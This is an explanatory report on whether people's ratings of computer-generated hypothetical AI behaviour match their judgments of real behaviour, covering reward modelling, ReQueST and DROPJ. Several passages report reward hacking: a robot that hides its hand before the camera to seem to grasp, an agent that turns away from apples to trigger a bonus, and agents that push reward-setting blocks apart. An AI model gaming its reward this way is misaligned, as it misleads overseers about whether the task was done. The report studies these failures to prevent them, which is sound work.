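# Whether human judgments of hypothetical AI behaviour predict judgments of the real thing

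## Judging behaviour that has not happened

Many AI systems learn what to aim for from people's judgments of behaviour. For example, a person watches a car drive and rates the driving, or says which of two drives was better, and training then pushes the system towards what people liked. In most such methods people judge what the system actually did, but in some they rate a computer-generated video of behaviour that never happened.

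A person at a desk might watch two seconds of generated video in which a car swerves off the road onto the grass, and rate it. The same person might instead rate a real swerve, perhaps after watching it from the passenger seat. They would probably call it bad driving in both cases, but it is much less clear that they would find the two equally bad, or would give up the same amount of speed to prevent them. If these judgments differ, a system that learned from the rating of the video will make choices that the passenger would not have wanted.

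A synthetic query is a generated behaviour that a person rates and that no system has carried out. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe a clip in which a racing-game car heads off the road as quickly as it can. Their program generated the clip so that a user could label it unsafe before any car drove that way, though in their experiments a second program stood in for the user. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, showed real people pairs of such clips, for example one car that stays on the road and one that veers onto the grass, and asked which was better.

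### Learning from comparisons

The person judges a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, such as where the car is, what the steering and brakes do, and where the car is next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that judgments of short trajectories could train a system on fairly complex tasks, even when people judged less than 1% of what it did. The agent (the program that acts) began by moving at random in video games and simulated robot bodies. Every so often, a contractor saw two clips of its attempts, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Answers took three to five seconds on average. From these answers, a neural network called the reward model learned to predict how good a person would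 find a behaviour, and the agent practised to maximise the predicted reward.

The link between a choice and a reward is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model gives every step of a clip a number. Add up the numbers for clip A and call the total R(A), and do the same for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

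Suppose two clips have three steps each. Clip A keeps to the road and scores 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 3. Clip B runs onto the grass at the end and scores 1, 1 and −1, for a total of 1. With a difference of 2, the formula predicts that A should be preferred about 88% of the time. If the totals were equal, it would predict 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

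In training, the developers know people's choices and need to find the rewards, so they use the formula in reverse. They adjust the network until its probabilities fit those choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B, which requires a large adjustment to the network. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

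In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this into a research programme. Their approach, which they called reward modelling, separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. They also noted that feedback on what an agent has already done comes too late if the behaviour was disastrous. One of their suggestions was to generate hypothetical scenarios and ask people about those.

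That takes a second network, a world model (also called a learned simulator or dynamics model), which learns from recorded experience to predict what happens after each action. Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 games of Car Racing, a simple computer game seen from above. One part of their network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers. Another predicted the next list from the current one and the driver's action, and a decoder turned the predictions back into pictures. A person could then use the arrow keys to drive through a world made entirely of the network's predictions. In this research, "real" behaviour means behaviour in the original game, which stands in for the road.

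### Why developers use invented behaviour

The most obvious reason is danger, since a car that learns by trial and error has to hit posts before it learns to avoid them. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that an agent trained directly in the racing game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. The agents that learned inside the world model spent none there during training. However, the recordings used to build that model included some deliberate mistakes, so someone still had to drive onto the grass, though far less often.

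Other failures are too rare to wait for. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, but it still uses a world model to generate events that its cars have seldom or never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant and a reckless driver leaving the road. Its engineers can also alter a recorded drive and replay it to see whether the car could safely have continued instead of yielding. Waymo's announcement discusses preparing and testing its driving software and does not mention human raters, but raters would need clips like these.

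Some harm is also slow to appear, and training cannot stop for years to wait for each outcome. Leike and colleagues give the example of introducing a new gene into an existing ecosystem. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), which presents ReQueST, a method for learning a reward from invented trajectories, mentions courses of drug treatment and the running of public transport.

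Hypothetical ratings are attractive when nobody can produce the real event safely, often or soon, but this also makes them hard to check, because there are no real ratings to compare them with. Research on people is useful here because the comparison is much easier to make. For example, an economist can ask what someone would pay for an object, and then offer to sell it to them.

### Four sources of error

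Ratings of hypothetical behaviour can mislead for at least four reasons, which this report separates because their remedies differ. The classification is the report's own, but published work contains examples of each reason.

The behaviour shown in a generated clip may not be what the system would do. World models contain errors, and some errors look like success. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one generated run reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven because it passes through a wall. People asked which run does the task better may well choose that one, which would be a reasonable choice if the system could really pass through the wall. Even a clip with accurate physics can be irrelevant if the system never meets that situation or would act differently in it.

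The video people are asked to judge may also be unclear or leave something out. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The developers had to add thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. That video showed the robot's actual behaviour, but generated videos can have further problems. Leike and colleagues warned that they might miss important details or make no sense to a human viewer, and Reddy and colleagues got incomprehensible driving clips until they put tighter limits on how their program composed them. Some things do not show up on video at all. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, from the standard scoring of simulated robot tasks because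 a person watching the robot cannot see them.

A rater may also see an accurate clip clearly but answer carelessly, because the answer is unlikely to affect them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five people how much they would pay to swap one chatbot response for a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such sums. No money changed hands, and they acknowledge that real payment would have been ideal. Similarly, a person who rates driving clips may influence how a car drives one day, but will probably never ride in it.

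The remaining problem is that the rater has not lived with the outcome. Someone who has never been in a car as it left the road can take the question seriously, even be paid for a careful answer, and still be wrong about how they would feel afterwards. Reddy and colleagues concede something similar for tasks that play out over a long time, where they say users may be unable to evaluate the system's performance meaningfully. A better simulator could in principle correct the physics and the images, but it would leave the rater just as detached from the outcome.

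### Level, order and trade-off

The claim that hypothetical judgments "predict" real ones can mean several things. It can mean that the scores match, so a drive rated three out of ten on the screen would also be rated three out of ten on the road. It can mean that the order matches, so the person would prefer the same one of two drives in both settings. Or it can mean that the person trades one good for another at the same rate, so someone who would accept at most five extra minutes of travel to avoid one trip onto the grass on the screen would have the same limit when the grass is real.

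Training does not always need to identify a single reward function from people's answers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail how many different reward functions can fit the same set of answers, even an unlimited set. The paper treats this ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the answers would lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best way to drive.

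The level mostly passes that test. Add 10 to every step in the earlier example and the two clips total 33 and 31 instead of 3 and 1. The difference is still 2 and the probability is still 0.88. Comparisons contain no trace of the extra 10, and an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps has no use for it, because every course of action gains the same amount. Christiano and colleagues simply shifted their rewards to an average of zero. So a person who would mark everything two points lower in real life does no damage to training. (The level matters a great deal for a different decision, which is whether a system is good enough to release at all.)

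The order of people's preferences matters, because if they prefer one drive on the screen and the other on the road, training pushes the agent the wrong way. The strength of their preferences matters too, because an agent has to choose under uncertainty. Nearly everybody would rank a quick drive by a shortcut above a slow drive by the main road, and both above a crash. Suppose the shortcut ends in a crash one time in twenty. If the quick drive is worth 3, the slow one 2 and the crash −10, the shortcut averages 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35, and the agent takes it. If the crash is worth −40, the average drops to 0.85 and the agent takes the main road, although the ranking is the same. A person who is calmer about generated crashes than about real ones could therefore rank these outcomes perfectly and still train the car to drive recklessly.

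Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this for chatbots. No training method that receives only answers of the form "this response beats that one" can guarantee finding the model its developer would most prefer, because correcting a dangerous medical error and correcting a spelling mistake each count as one win. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula hope to infer the strength of a preference from how often people express it, such as 88 times in a hundred or 98. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would nearly always choose the medically safe answer, and would choose the correctly spelled one about as often, so the formula would value the two corrections alike. Real datasets also usually contain each pair only once, so developers can't measure how often people prefer one response to the other.

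Sometimes the raters don't decide how to weigh good behaviour against unsafe behaviour. In the experiments of Reddy and colleagues, the simulated user only labelled moments as good, neutral or unsafe, and the researchers set the value of each label. In the racing game a good moment scored 10 and an unsafe one scored −1, so one new patch of road offset ten steps on the grass. In a navigation task with a trap, they set the values at 1 and −10. Ratings of hypothetical behaviour could predict ratings of real behaviour perfectly and still not help if the researchers chose the wrong values.

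When people rate hypothetical behaviour for training, they need to rank the options and weigh trade-offs as they would if the behaviour were real. Hypothetical bias, the economists' name for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay, can be large without harming training, as long as it inflates every sum by the same factor. A much smaller bias could do real harm if it affected ratings of safety but not of speed.

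## ReQueST: learning a reward from invented trajectories

Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation") so that the agent takes no action while the reward model learns what the user wants. They published the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020.

The method has five steps:

1. The developers record some behaviour, such as random driving or safe driving by an expert. They train one model to generate plausible starting situations and another, the dynamics model, to predict what follows each action.
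2. A program uses these models to compose a trajectory that would be informative to label.
3. The user labels every transition in it as good, neutral or unsafe. A transition is one state, the action there and the next state.
4. The developers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far and go back to step 2.
5. When the user is satisfied with the reward model's predictions, the agent starts work.

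The reward model is an ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same task with the same labels. Their predictions tend to be similar for behaviour that resembles the labelled examples and to differ for behaviour that doesn't, so the program can use the differences to identify where it needs more labels.

The agent in the last step plans ahead using model-predictive control. At each moment it runs possible sequences of actions through the dynamics model, adds up the predicted rewards, takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. Leike and Reddy contrast this with learning by trial and error, because a planning agent can foresee an unsafe state without entering it. This works only if the dynamics model predicts the state correctly and the reward model scores it as unsafe.

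### How the program composes a query

In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory τ (the Greek letter tau) that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) is a score for how useful a label would be. p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the two models, so log p(τ) falls as the trajectory becomes less believable. The researchers choose λ (lambda), which sets how much usefulness the program gives up to make the trajectory more believable.

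For example, two clips might each have three steps and equally likely starting points. In the first clip, the dynamics model gives every step a probability of 0.5, so log p is about −2.1. In the second, two steps have a probability of 0.5 and the other is a sudden jump with a probability of 0.001, so log p is about −8.3. If the first clip scores 1 for usefulness and the second scores 3, the program picks the clip with the jump when λ is 0, because only usefulness counts. When λ is 1, the totals are −1.1 and −5.3, and it picks the ordinary clip. The choice flips when λ is about 0.32.

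The program calculates how a small change to each number in the trajectory would alter the total, adjusts the numbers to raise the total, and repeats. This produces behaviour that appears in none of the recordings, without the program having to try trajectories one by one.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, which specialists call acquisition functions. Each one produces a different kind of query.

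The first looks for behaviour on which the ensemble's predictions disagree. Suppose four networks estimate the chance that a moment is unsafe, and two output 90% while the other two output 10%. At least two of them are badly wrong, and one label helps to show which. In the car racing game, this search produced a clip of a car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down.

Another version looks for the trajectory with the highest predicted reward. An agent that maximises predicted reward will head for this behaviour, so a mistake here does the most damage. If the reward model has wrongly learned to value something, the user sees it in the query before the agent can act on it. With a well-trained reward model, the clip showed a car following the road and taking a bend.

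The program also searches for trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of unsafe behaviour, such as the car that leaves the road as fast as it can. An agent that is trying to do well would rarely produce these examples, and without them the reward model may be poor at identifying disasters.

The last version ignores predicted reward and looks for trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled. This guards against mistakes that the ensemble can't detect, since all the networks may make the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar situation. In the racing game it produced a car that stayed still, presumably because few of the earlier clips had shown one. Leike and Reddy found that how useful each kind of query is depends on the task and on how many labels the user has already given.

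### A trap in the far corner

In the simplest sequential test, the agent is a point moving in a square. It has to reach a goal region near the lower left corner and avoid a trap near the upper right. During training it starts at the lower left, at (0, 0). During testing it starts at the upper right, at (1, 1), and has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

This is a deliberately severe case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. An agent that learns by acting in the training environment finds the goal almost at once and has no reason to cross the square. The user can label only what the agent does, so nobody labels the trap. The reward models trained this way gave the trap no penalty and also got the extent of the goal wrong.

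ReQueST can compose a query anywhere in the square. For this task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement into the program instead of learning them from recordings. Each query was a single step, so the user saw a point move from one place to another and labelled the move. The user labelled queries in and around the trap "unsafe", although no agent had been there.

The early queries also exposed reward hacking, where the reward model gives a high score to behaviour the person does not want. After only a few labels, a network has to guess the reward across most of the square, and it may predict the goal's reward in places well outside it. An agent at that stage could settle in one of these places without reaching the goal. The search for high predicted reward finds the same places, the user labels them as worthless, and retraining removes the false reward. Reddy and colleagues could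 therefore correct this kind of error before they deployed the agent.

Leike and Reddy report that the ReQueST agent's crash rate in the test fell from about 90% to zero as the number of queries grew. The baselines (earlier methods adapted for comparison) still crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of runs. The ReQueST agent's success rate fluctuated between roughly 60% and 80%. In the remaining runs, the agent evidently avoided the trap but didn't reach the goal.

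The car racing game is harder because the states are pictures and the dynamics model has to learn how they change. The best ReQueST agents scored close to 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000.

The third domain was classifying handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. This task involves no sequence of actions, so it mainly tests whether the program can generate useful examples to label. ReQueST again did better than the baselines when the test conditions differed from those in training.

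All of these are small test problems. Leike and Reddy note that they had tested the method only in simulated domains with fairly simple dynamics, and that good models of complicated visual scenes can be hard to get.

### Realism against information

Reddy and colleagues varied λ to see how realistic a query needs to be. In the navigation task, the best setting was 0, which let the program ignore realism. In car racing, it was best to keep every query feasible under the dynamics model. One way to guarantee this is to have the program choose only the starting state and the actions, then use the model to compute the later states.

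The difference makes sense given how the two tasks represent a state. In the square, a state is essentially a position, and the agent might really be at any position. An impossible jump into the trap still ends in the trap, so the label remains useful. In the racing game, a network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and the program works with those lists. Most lists of numbers don't correspond to any sensible view of a road, and a search that can choose the numbers freely may pick one that doesn't, which is probably how the program produced its incomprehensible clips.

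The researchers' method for choosing λ has a weakness. They measured which setting led to the best reward model using labels from a program, which can label a clip even if it makes no visual sense. A human rater who saw the car jump from the middle of the road to the middle of a field might be confused about what it had done, or whether it had done anything. For people, the best setting would probably produce more realistic clips, though these would be less informative.

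Even a high value of λ only makes a query realistic according to the learned model. If the model contains an error, such as letting a car drive through a wall, it can still assign a high probability to a clip that includes the error.

In an appendix experiment where the training and test conditions matched, labels on real trajectories produced results as good as those from synthetic queries, or better. One would expect this if synthetic queries help mainly by covering situations that ordinary behaviour never reaches. When the system won't meet such situations later, labels on them are partly wasted. Synthetic queries are more useful when the system will meet them, or when reaching them would be dangerous.

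The same program labelled both kinds of trajectory by the same rule, so the comparison only showed which behaviour was more useful to label. The result isn't evidence about the quality of people's labels, such as whether they judge real driving more accurately than invented driving.

### A program in place of the user

Reddy and colleagues explain on the *ReQueST* code page that all their experiments took labels from a "synthetic oracle" instead of a real human. This oracle is a program that has access to the true reward and uses it to label whatever it receives. Researchers often use such programs because they can label thousands of queries at almost no cost. They also provide a correct answer to check the reward model against, which is hard to get from a person.

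However, because the user was simulated, the experiment could not test whether hypothetical judgments match real ones. Let h(τ) be the label a person gives to a trajectory on the screen, and r(τ) the label the same person would give if it really happened. Ratings are a faithful signal of real judgments if h and r agree on the order of trajectories and on the trade-offs between them. The simulated user computes both labels with the same function, so h(τ) equals r(τ) for every possible trajectory.

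In the navigation task, none of the four sources of error from the previous section could arise. The researchers had written the rules of movement themselves, so the physics was right. The simulated user was a program that could not misperceive what happened or answer carelessly, and it could not experience the trap in a way that might change its judgments. In car racing, the learned dynamics could be wrong, but the simulated user still could not react as a passenger would to a real swerve.

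The experiments do show that the queries are informative. Given correct labels, ReQueST can learn about a danger before any agent encounters it, and can do so better than methods that have to wait for the encounter. If even perfect answers didn't help, there would be little point in studying people's answers to these queries.

One could reply that the labels are so simple that people would nearly always agree with the program. A car in a field is off the road whether it appears in a generated clip or in real life. Users only choose the label, and the researchers set its value, so someone who is calmer about generated crashes will still choose "unsafe". This is a reasonable defence of the method in easy cases, because asking for categories protects the training from some of the differences in how strongly people react that would distort a numerical rating.

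The defence is weaker near the boundary between two labels. If one wheel touches the grass, a viewer at a desk might call it neutral, while a passenger who felt the car slip might call it unsafe. Such moments are likely to be more common in ReQueST's queries than in everyday driving, because some queries are chosen for the reward model's uncertainty about them. Disagreements between screen and real labels can therefore be more common in the training data too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labels differ for 2% of ordinary moments and 25% of moments at the road's edge. If a typical drive spends 4% of its time at the edge, the labels differ for about 3% of the drive. If half the moments in the queries are at the edge, the labels differ for 13.5% of those moments overall.

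ReQueST's ability to correct reward hacking is limited in a similar way. The loop finds behaviour that the reward model values too highly and lets the user mark it down, but the user judges it from the clip. If a manoeuvre looks fine on the screen but would be frightening in the car, the user labels it good, the reward model learns this, and further queries of the same kind only confirm it. The method removes differences between the reward model and h, but any difference between h and r remains in the trained agent.

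### When people answered composed questions

Computer scientists composed questions for human labellers long before ReQueST, and one early attempt went badly. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes work from 1992 in which Eric Baum and Kevin Lang trained a neural network to recognise handwritten characters. Their program generated images and asked people what they showed. Many of the images were artificial hybrids of several characters and contained no recognisable symbol.

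In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) explain why this derailed the project. The program's queries were typically about something like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. These queries made sense because the program needed to find the boundary between the two digits. They add that psychologists had found more generally that people are usually inconsistent about where exactly a concept ends.

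ReQueST's digit task used images much like Baum and Lang's, but a program labelled them. The program followed a fixed rule that gave the same answer every time, however strange the image, so the problem that had stopped the earlier project could not arise.

Angluin and colleagues proposed letting the labeller answer "I don't know", and then allowing the trained system to classify those cases in any way. If nobody can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it hardly matters which label the system gives it. This is much harder to accept for driving, because cars do run along the edge of the road, and the agent has to act there whether or not the raters could agree.

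Learning algorithms that compose their own questions have worked well when a person wasn't the one answering. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed and ran experiments on yeast, mixing a growth medium, adding a mutant strain and recording whether it grew. Its materials cost a third as much as running the cheapest experiments first would have, and a hundredth as much as running randomly generated ones. The labels described real events, so there was no gap between a hypothetical answer and a real one.

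Robotics researchers Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) later returned to human judges in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their program generated pairs of short drives and asked which was better. It also composed the situation around the car, including the movements of another vehicle. The researchers assumed that a person's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and closeness to the other car. The program searched for the question whose answer would rule out the most remaining sets of weights, a method they called "volume removal". It learned faster than alternatives that didn't choose or compose their questions this way, and the researchers then tried it with real people.

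These queries obeyed the simulator's laws of motion, so they avoided the worst of Baum and Lang's problem, but they could still be very hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, when the answer could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range most neatly, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

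They also prove that volume removal gives its highest score to a question with two identical options. For a pair of clips, the method scores a question by 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the possible sets of weights. Identical clips give each answer a probability of 0.5, so the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the maximum. The method works in practice only because the computer usually fails to find this optimum and stops at a more useful question.

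Bıyık and colleagues replace the score with information gain, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the robot's uncertainty about the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the person's weights)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the two clips are identical, the robot's prediction of the person's choice has 1 bit of uncertainty, but the person is equally unsure which to choose, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the possible sets of weights clearly favour one clip and half clearly favour the other, the prediction still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but the person knows the answer, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

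They tested both methods with real people, 15 on simulated tasks and 12 on a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. That comparison again used simulated trajectories, so it confirmed that the method had learned what people liked on the screen.

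ReQueST can in principle avoid some hopeless questions in the same way. Networks trained on inconsistent answers may all come to predict a 50% chance of "unsafe", and when their predictions agree there is little reason to ask again. But the networks can learn this only from inconsistent answers, and a simulated user that is never unsure provides no information about which clips a person would find confusing.

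Simulated users are sometimes a reasonable guide to a method's performance. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) obtained results with real users that agreed with those from simulated ones. This suggests that people can give the kind of answers the algorithms expect, but it doesn't show whether they would judge the same behaviour the same way on a screen and in real life.

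More recent work has moved closer to physical robots while keeping the judgments hypothetical. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method that generates both the robot's movements and its surroundings, people chose between pairs of simulated paths, shown as arrows over a picture of the scene. They answered six questions per task and found CRED's queries easier to evaluate than those of the other methods. The researchers then ran the learned rewards on physical robots, but they measured the rewards' accuracy against a "ground truth" defined by their own instructions to the participants. The study could therefore measure how well people apply a given standard to drawings of a robot's path, but not whether they liked how the robot moved.

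The obvious next step for ReQueST was to replace the program with people, and Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later did so in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*.

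## People rating scenes from a learned simulator

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues paid contractors for both the recordings that trained the simulator and the ratings that trained the reward model. The setting was also more complicated than a flat racing track.

The agent has a first-person view of a small three-dimensional arena and eats apples by moving close to them. Two apples lie in the open, and a third sits behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge, which ends the game. In the other version the hazard is a pair of red blocks. The distance between the blocks sets the reward that an ordinary learning agent receives, so it can get a high reward by pushing them apart without eating anything. The researchers counted any contact with the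 blocks as unsafe because they wanted to know whether an agent would leave its own reward mechanism alone.

### Drawing a reward

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours walking around the arena. The researchers told them to explore it as thoroughly as possible while staying away from the hazard. Together they made about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each, which the researchers used to train the simulator.

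The raters then watched clips from the simulator and drew a reward sketch for each one. This is a curve that gives a reward for every moment of the clip. The rater moves the mouse across a drawing area to play the clip forwards or backwards, and draws a line that is high where the agent is doing well and low where it is doing badly. The instructions specified the heights:

| What the clip shows | Height to draw |
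|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| The agent moving closer to it | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The agent too close to the edge or a red block | −10 |
| A picture too blurry to understand | 0 |

If the agent was near both an apple and a hazard, the rater was supposed to draw −10.

One contractor sketched 500 clips showing the results of random movements in eight hours. The researchers trained a reward model on these sketches, then used a program to find 100 clips with very high predicted reward and 100 with very low predicted reward. One contractor sketched those 200 clips in two hours.

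Rahtz and colleagues also tried the simpler labels from the original ReQueST: good, neutral and unsafe. With these, the agent ate barely one apple per game. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A sketch is more informative because it gives some reward whenever an apple comes into view.

But the sketches gave the highest reward for being next to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. To make the agent eat, the researchers programmed a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats an apple and the apple vanishes. The reward model used a scale from −1 to 1, so a drawn height of 10 became 1. The contractors' instructions were that avoiding the hazard mattered more than eating apples,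 but the researchers had again set the actual trade-off, and on this scale one apple could outweigh dozens of steps beside the edge.

In the cliff version, the finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its games. Standard reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error in the real arena, produced an agent that ate all three, but only after more than 900 falls, even in the best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes contractors made while recording.

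In the version with the blocks, the standard agent mostly learned to push them apart, and only ReQueST produced agents that could do the task.

The researchers then removed every recording that contained an unsafe moment and repeated the whole process with new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one. The ratings could therefore teach an agent to avoid a fall even when the simulator had never been trained on one, probably because raters had to mark the approach to the edge as well as the fall.

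### Faults in the pictures and the sketches

The clips were only 96 by 72 pixels, and the simulator made obvious mistakes. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. In the version with the blocks, the agent had to start each game facing them, because otherwise the simulator would "hallucinate" blocks in arbitrary places. Raters had instructions to ignore an apple if they weren't sure it was there, and to treat one that vanished and came back as a new apple. These rules kept the sketches consistent, but they meant that people rated what the clips showed, including the mistakes, rather than what would have happened in the arena.

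In principle, developers could also use a learned simulator to check that a finished agent is safe before they release it. Rahtz and colleagues' simulator could help to train an agent, but they concluded that it wasn't good enough for this check because it didn't stay coherent for a whole game or match the real arena closely enough.

They had trouble checking the reward model too. The usual method is to hold back some of the ratings and measure the model's error in predicting them, but this error was a poor guide to how well the agent performed. One reason was that the clips didn't necessarily cover the situations the agent later met. Another was that the heights varied from sketch to sketch, since it is hard to judge the distance to an apple consistently, especially in a blurry picture. Small differences mattered because of the bonus. If the rater drew 6.5 instead of 7.5 for an apple at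 a certain distance, the predicted reward might never reach 0.7.

The researchers got their good results with a reward model whose settings they chose by looking at how well the agents did in the "real" arena. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real-world task. They also cleaned up the ratings by training a small reward model, checking the sketches it fitted worst and correcting any errors, and they repeated this until they found no more.

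One of the remaining failures was reward hacking. The agent would sometimes walk up to an apple and turn sharply away, which put the apple out of view, lowered the predicted reward and triggered the bonus. The agent could then turn back and do it again. The raters were right to draw 0 when no apple was visible, so the mistake was in the bonus rule that the researchers had added.

### Driving in the simulator and giving a reason

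*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) presented MoP-RL, which learns from comparisons between pairs of simulated trajectories. All of the comparisons came from a program that made no mistakes. In July 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues published a study of DROPJ, which uses comparisons from people and also asks them about safety.

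In DROPJ, a user makes the clips by driving around inside the learned simulator, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose, whereas ReQueST uses a program to search for informative clips. In the racing game, the user made ten drives of about 30 seconds each. The researchers' version of ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each clip, so the user would have had to wait about four hours for the clips behind one of its best models. The human driver's clips were also more varied. But DROPJ lacks ReQueST's search for behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so it may leave more of those errors in place.

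The user then sees pairs of short clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe. If both are, the user also says which is better or that they are equal. The researchers call an answer that a clip is unsafe a "safety justification", because it gives the reason for preferring the other clip.

The reason changes the label the reward model learns from. In ordinary training on comparisons, the label is 1 if the person prefers the left clip, 0 if they prefer the right one and 0.5 if the clips are equal. DROPJ uses 1 and 0 only for pairs in which exactly one clip is unsafe. If both are safe, the label is 0.75 if the person prefers the left clip and 0.25 if they prefer the right one.

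For example, suppose the car on the left has barely moved and the car on the right has taken a bend well, with both on the road. The user answers yes, yes and right, so the label is 0.25. If p is the reward model's predicted probability that the left clip is better, the penalty in training is

−[0.25 × ln(p) + 0.75 × ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is smallest when p is 0.25, so training moves the rewards towards the difference that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for that value, about 1.1 in favour of the clip on the right. If the car on the left had driven onto the grass, the label would be 0 and the penalty would be −ln(1 − p), which keeps shrinking as p approaches 0, so training would keep pushing the two rewards further apart.

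This partly answers Whitfill and Slocum's objection that every preference counts as one win. But as in ReQueST, the researchers choose how much each kind of answer should count. Their choice had a large effect on the driving. The table shows three of the combinations that Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues tried in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the work, with 500 queries:

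| Label when both clips are safe | Label when only the preferred clip is safe | Average score | Steps on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.75 | −689 | 78.8% |

The fastest of these three cars came from weighting safety and ordinary preferences equally. When safety counted for more, the car slowed down for bends and stayed on the road, but when ordinary preferences counted for more, it spent most of its time on the grass.

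The researchers also built a harder game with potholes and other cars, where each hazard had its own weight and the user answered up to 1,500 queries. When they lowered the weight for potholes from 1 to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When they lowered the weight for grass instead, the car avoided nearly all the potholes but drove on the grass more. The weights are a useful control for developers, but because the researchers set them, the experiments provide little evidence about whether people make the same trade-offs in a simulator as in reality.

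### One rater, then two

One person supplied the ratings for the main comparison. The 500 queries for DROPJ took about 66 minutes, at roughly eight seconds each. ReQueST needed 3,675 labels of single moments, which took about 102 minutes plus computing time. Each trained agent then drove ten times in the original game. Standard reinforcement learning with access to the true score reached about 2,800 in that game.

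Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested a version with ReQueST's labels but clips from the human driver. It scored higher than ReQueST, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the two spent similar amounts of time on the grass. DROPJ scored clearly higher than this version (p = 0.0002) and drove on the grass less (p = 0.015). These tests compare ten drives by each trained agent, so they account for variation between race tracks but not between raters.

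A second person later judged 600 pairs using the DROPJ questions. Both raters skipped 172 of them, often because the picture contained hallucinations or the case was debatable. When both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 pairs with at least one unsafe clip (2%) and on 22 of the 97 pairs where both clips were safe (23%). They typically disagreed about a car that took a bend narrowly, zigzagged or drove close to the grass. The 2% figure is encouraging, but it covers only pairs that both people found clear enough to judge.

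The car trained on the second rater's answers scored 2,086 and also never touched the grass, but it went near the edge of the road slightly more often. The researchers think this is because the second rater usually called borderline clips safe, while the first called them unsafe or skipped them. This is probably the best evidence in either study that a judgment about a generated clip can affect real driving in the expected way.

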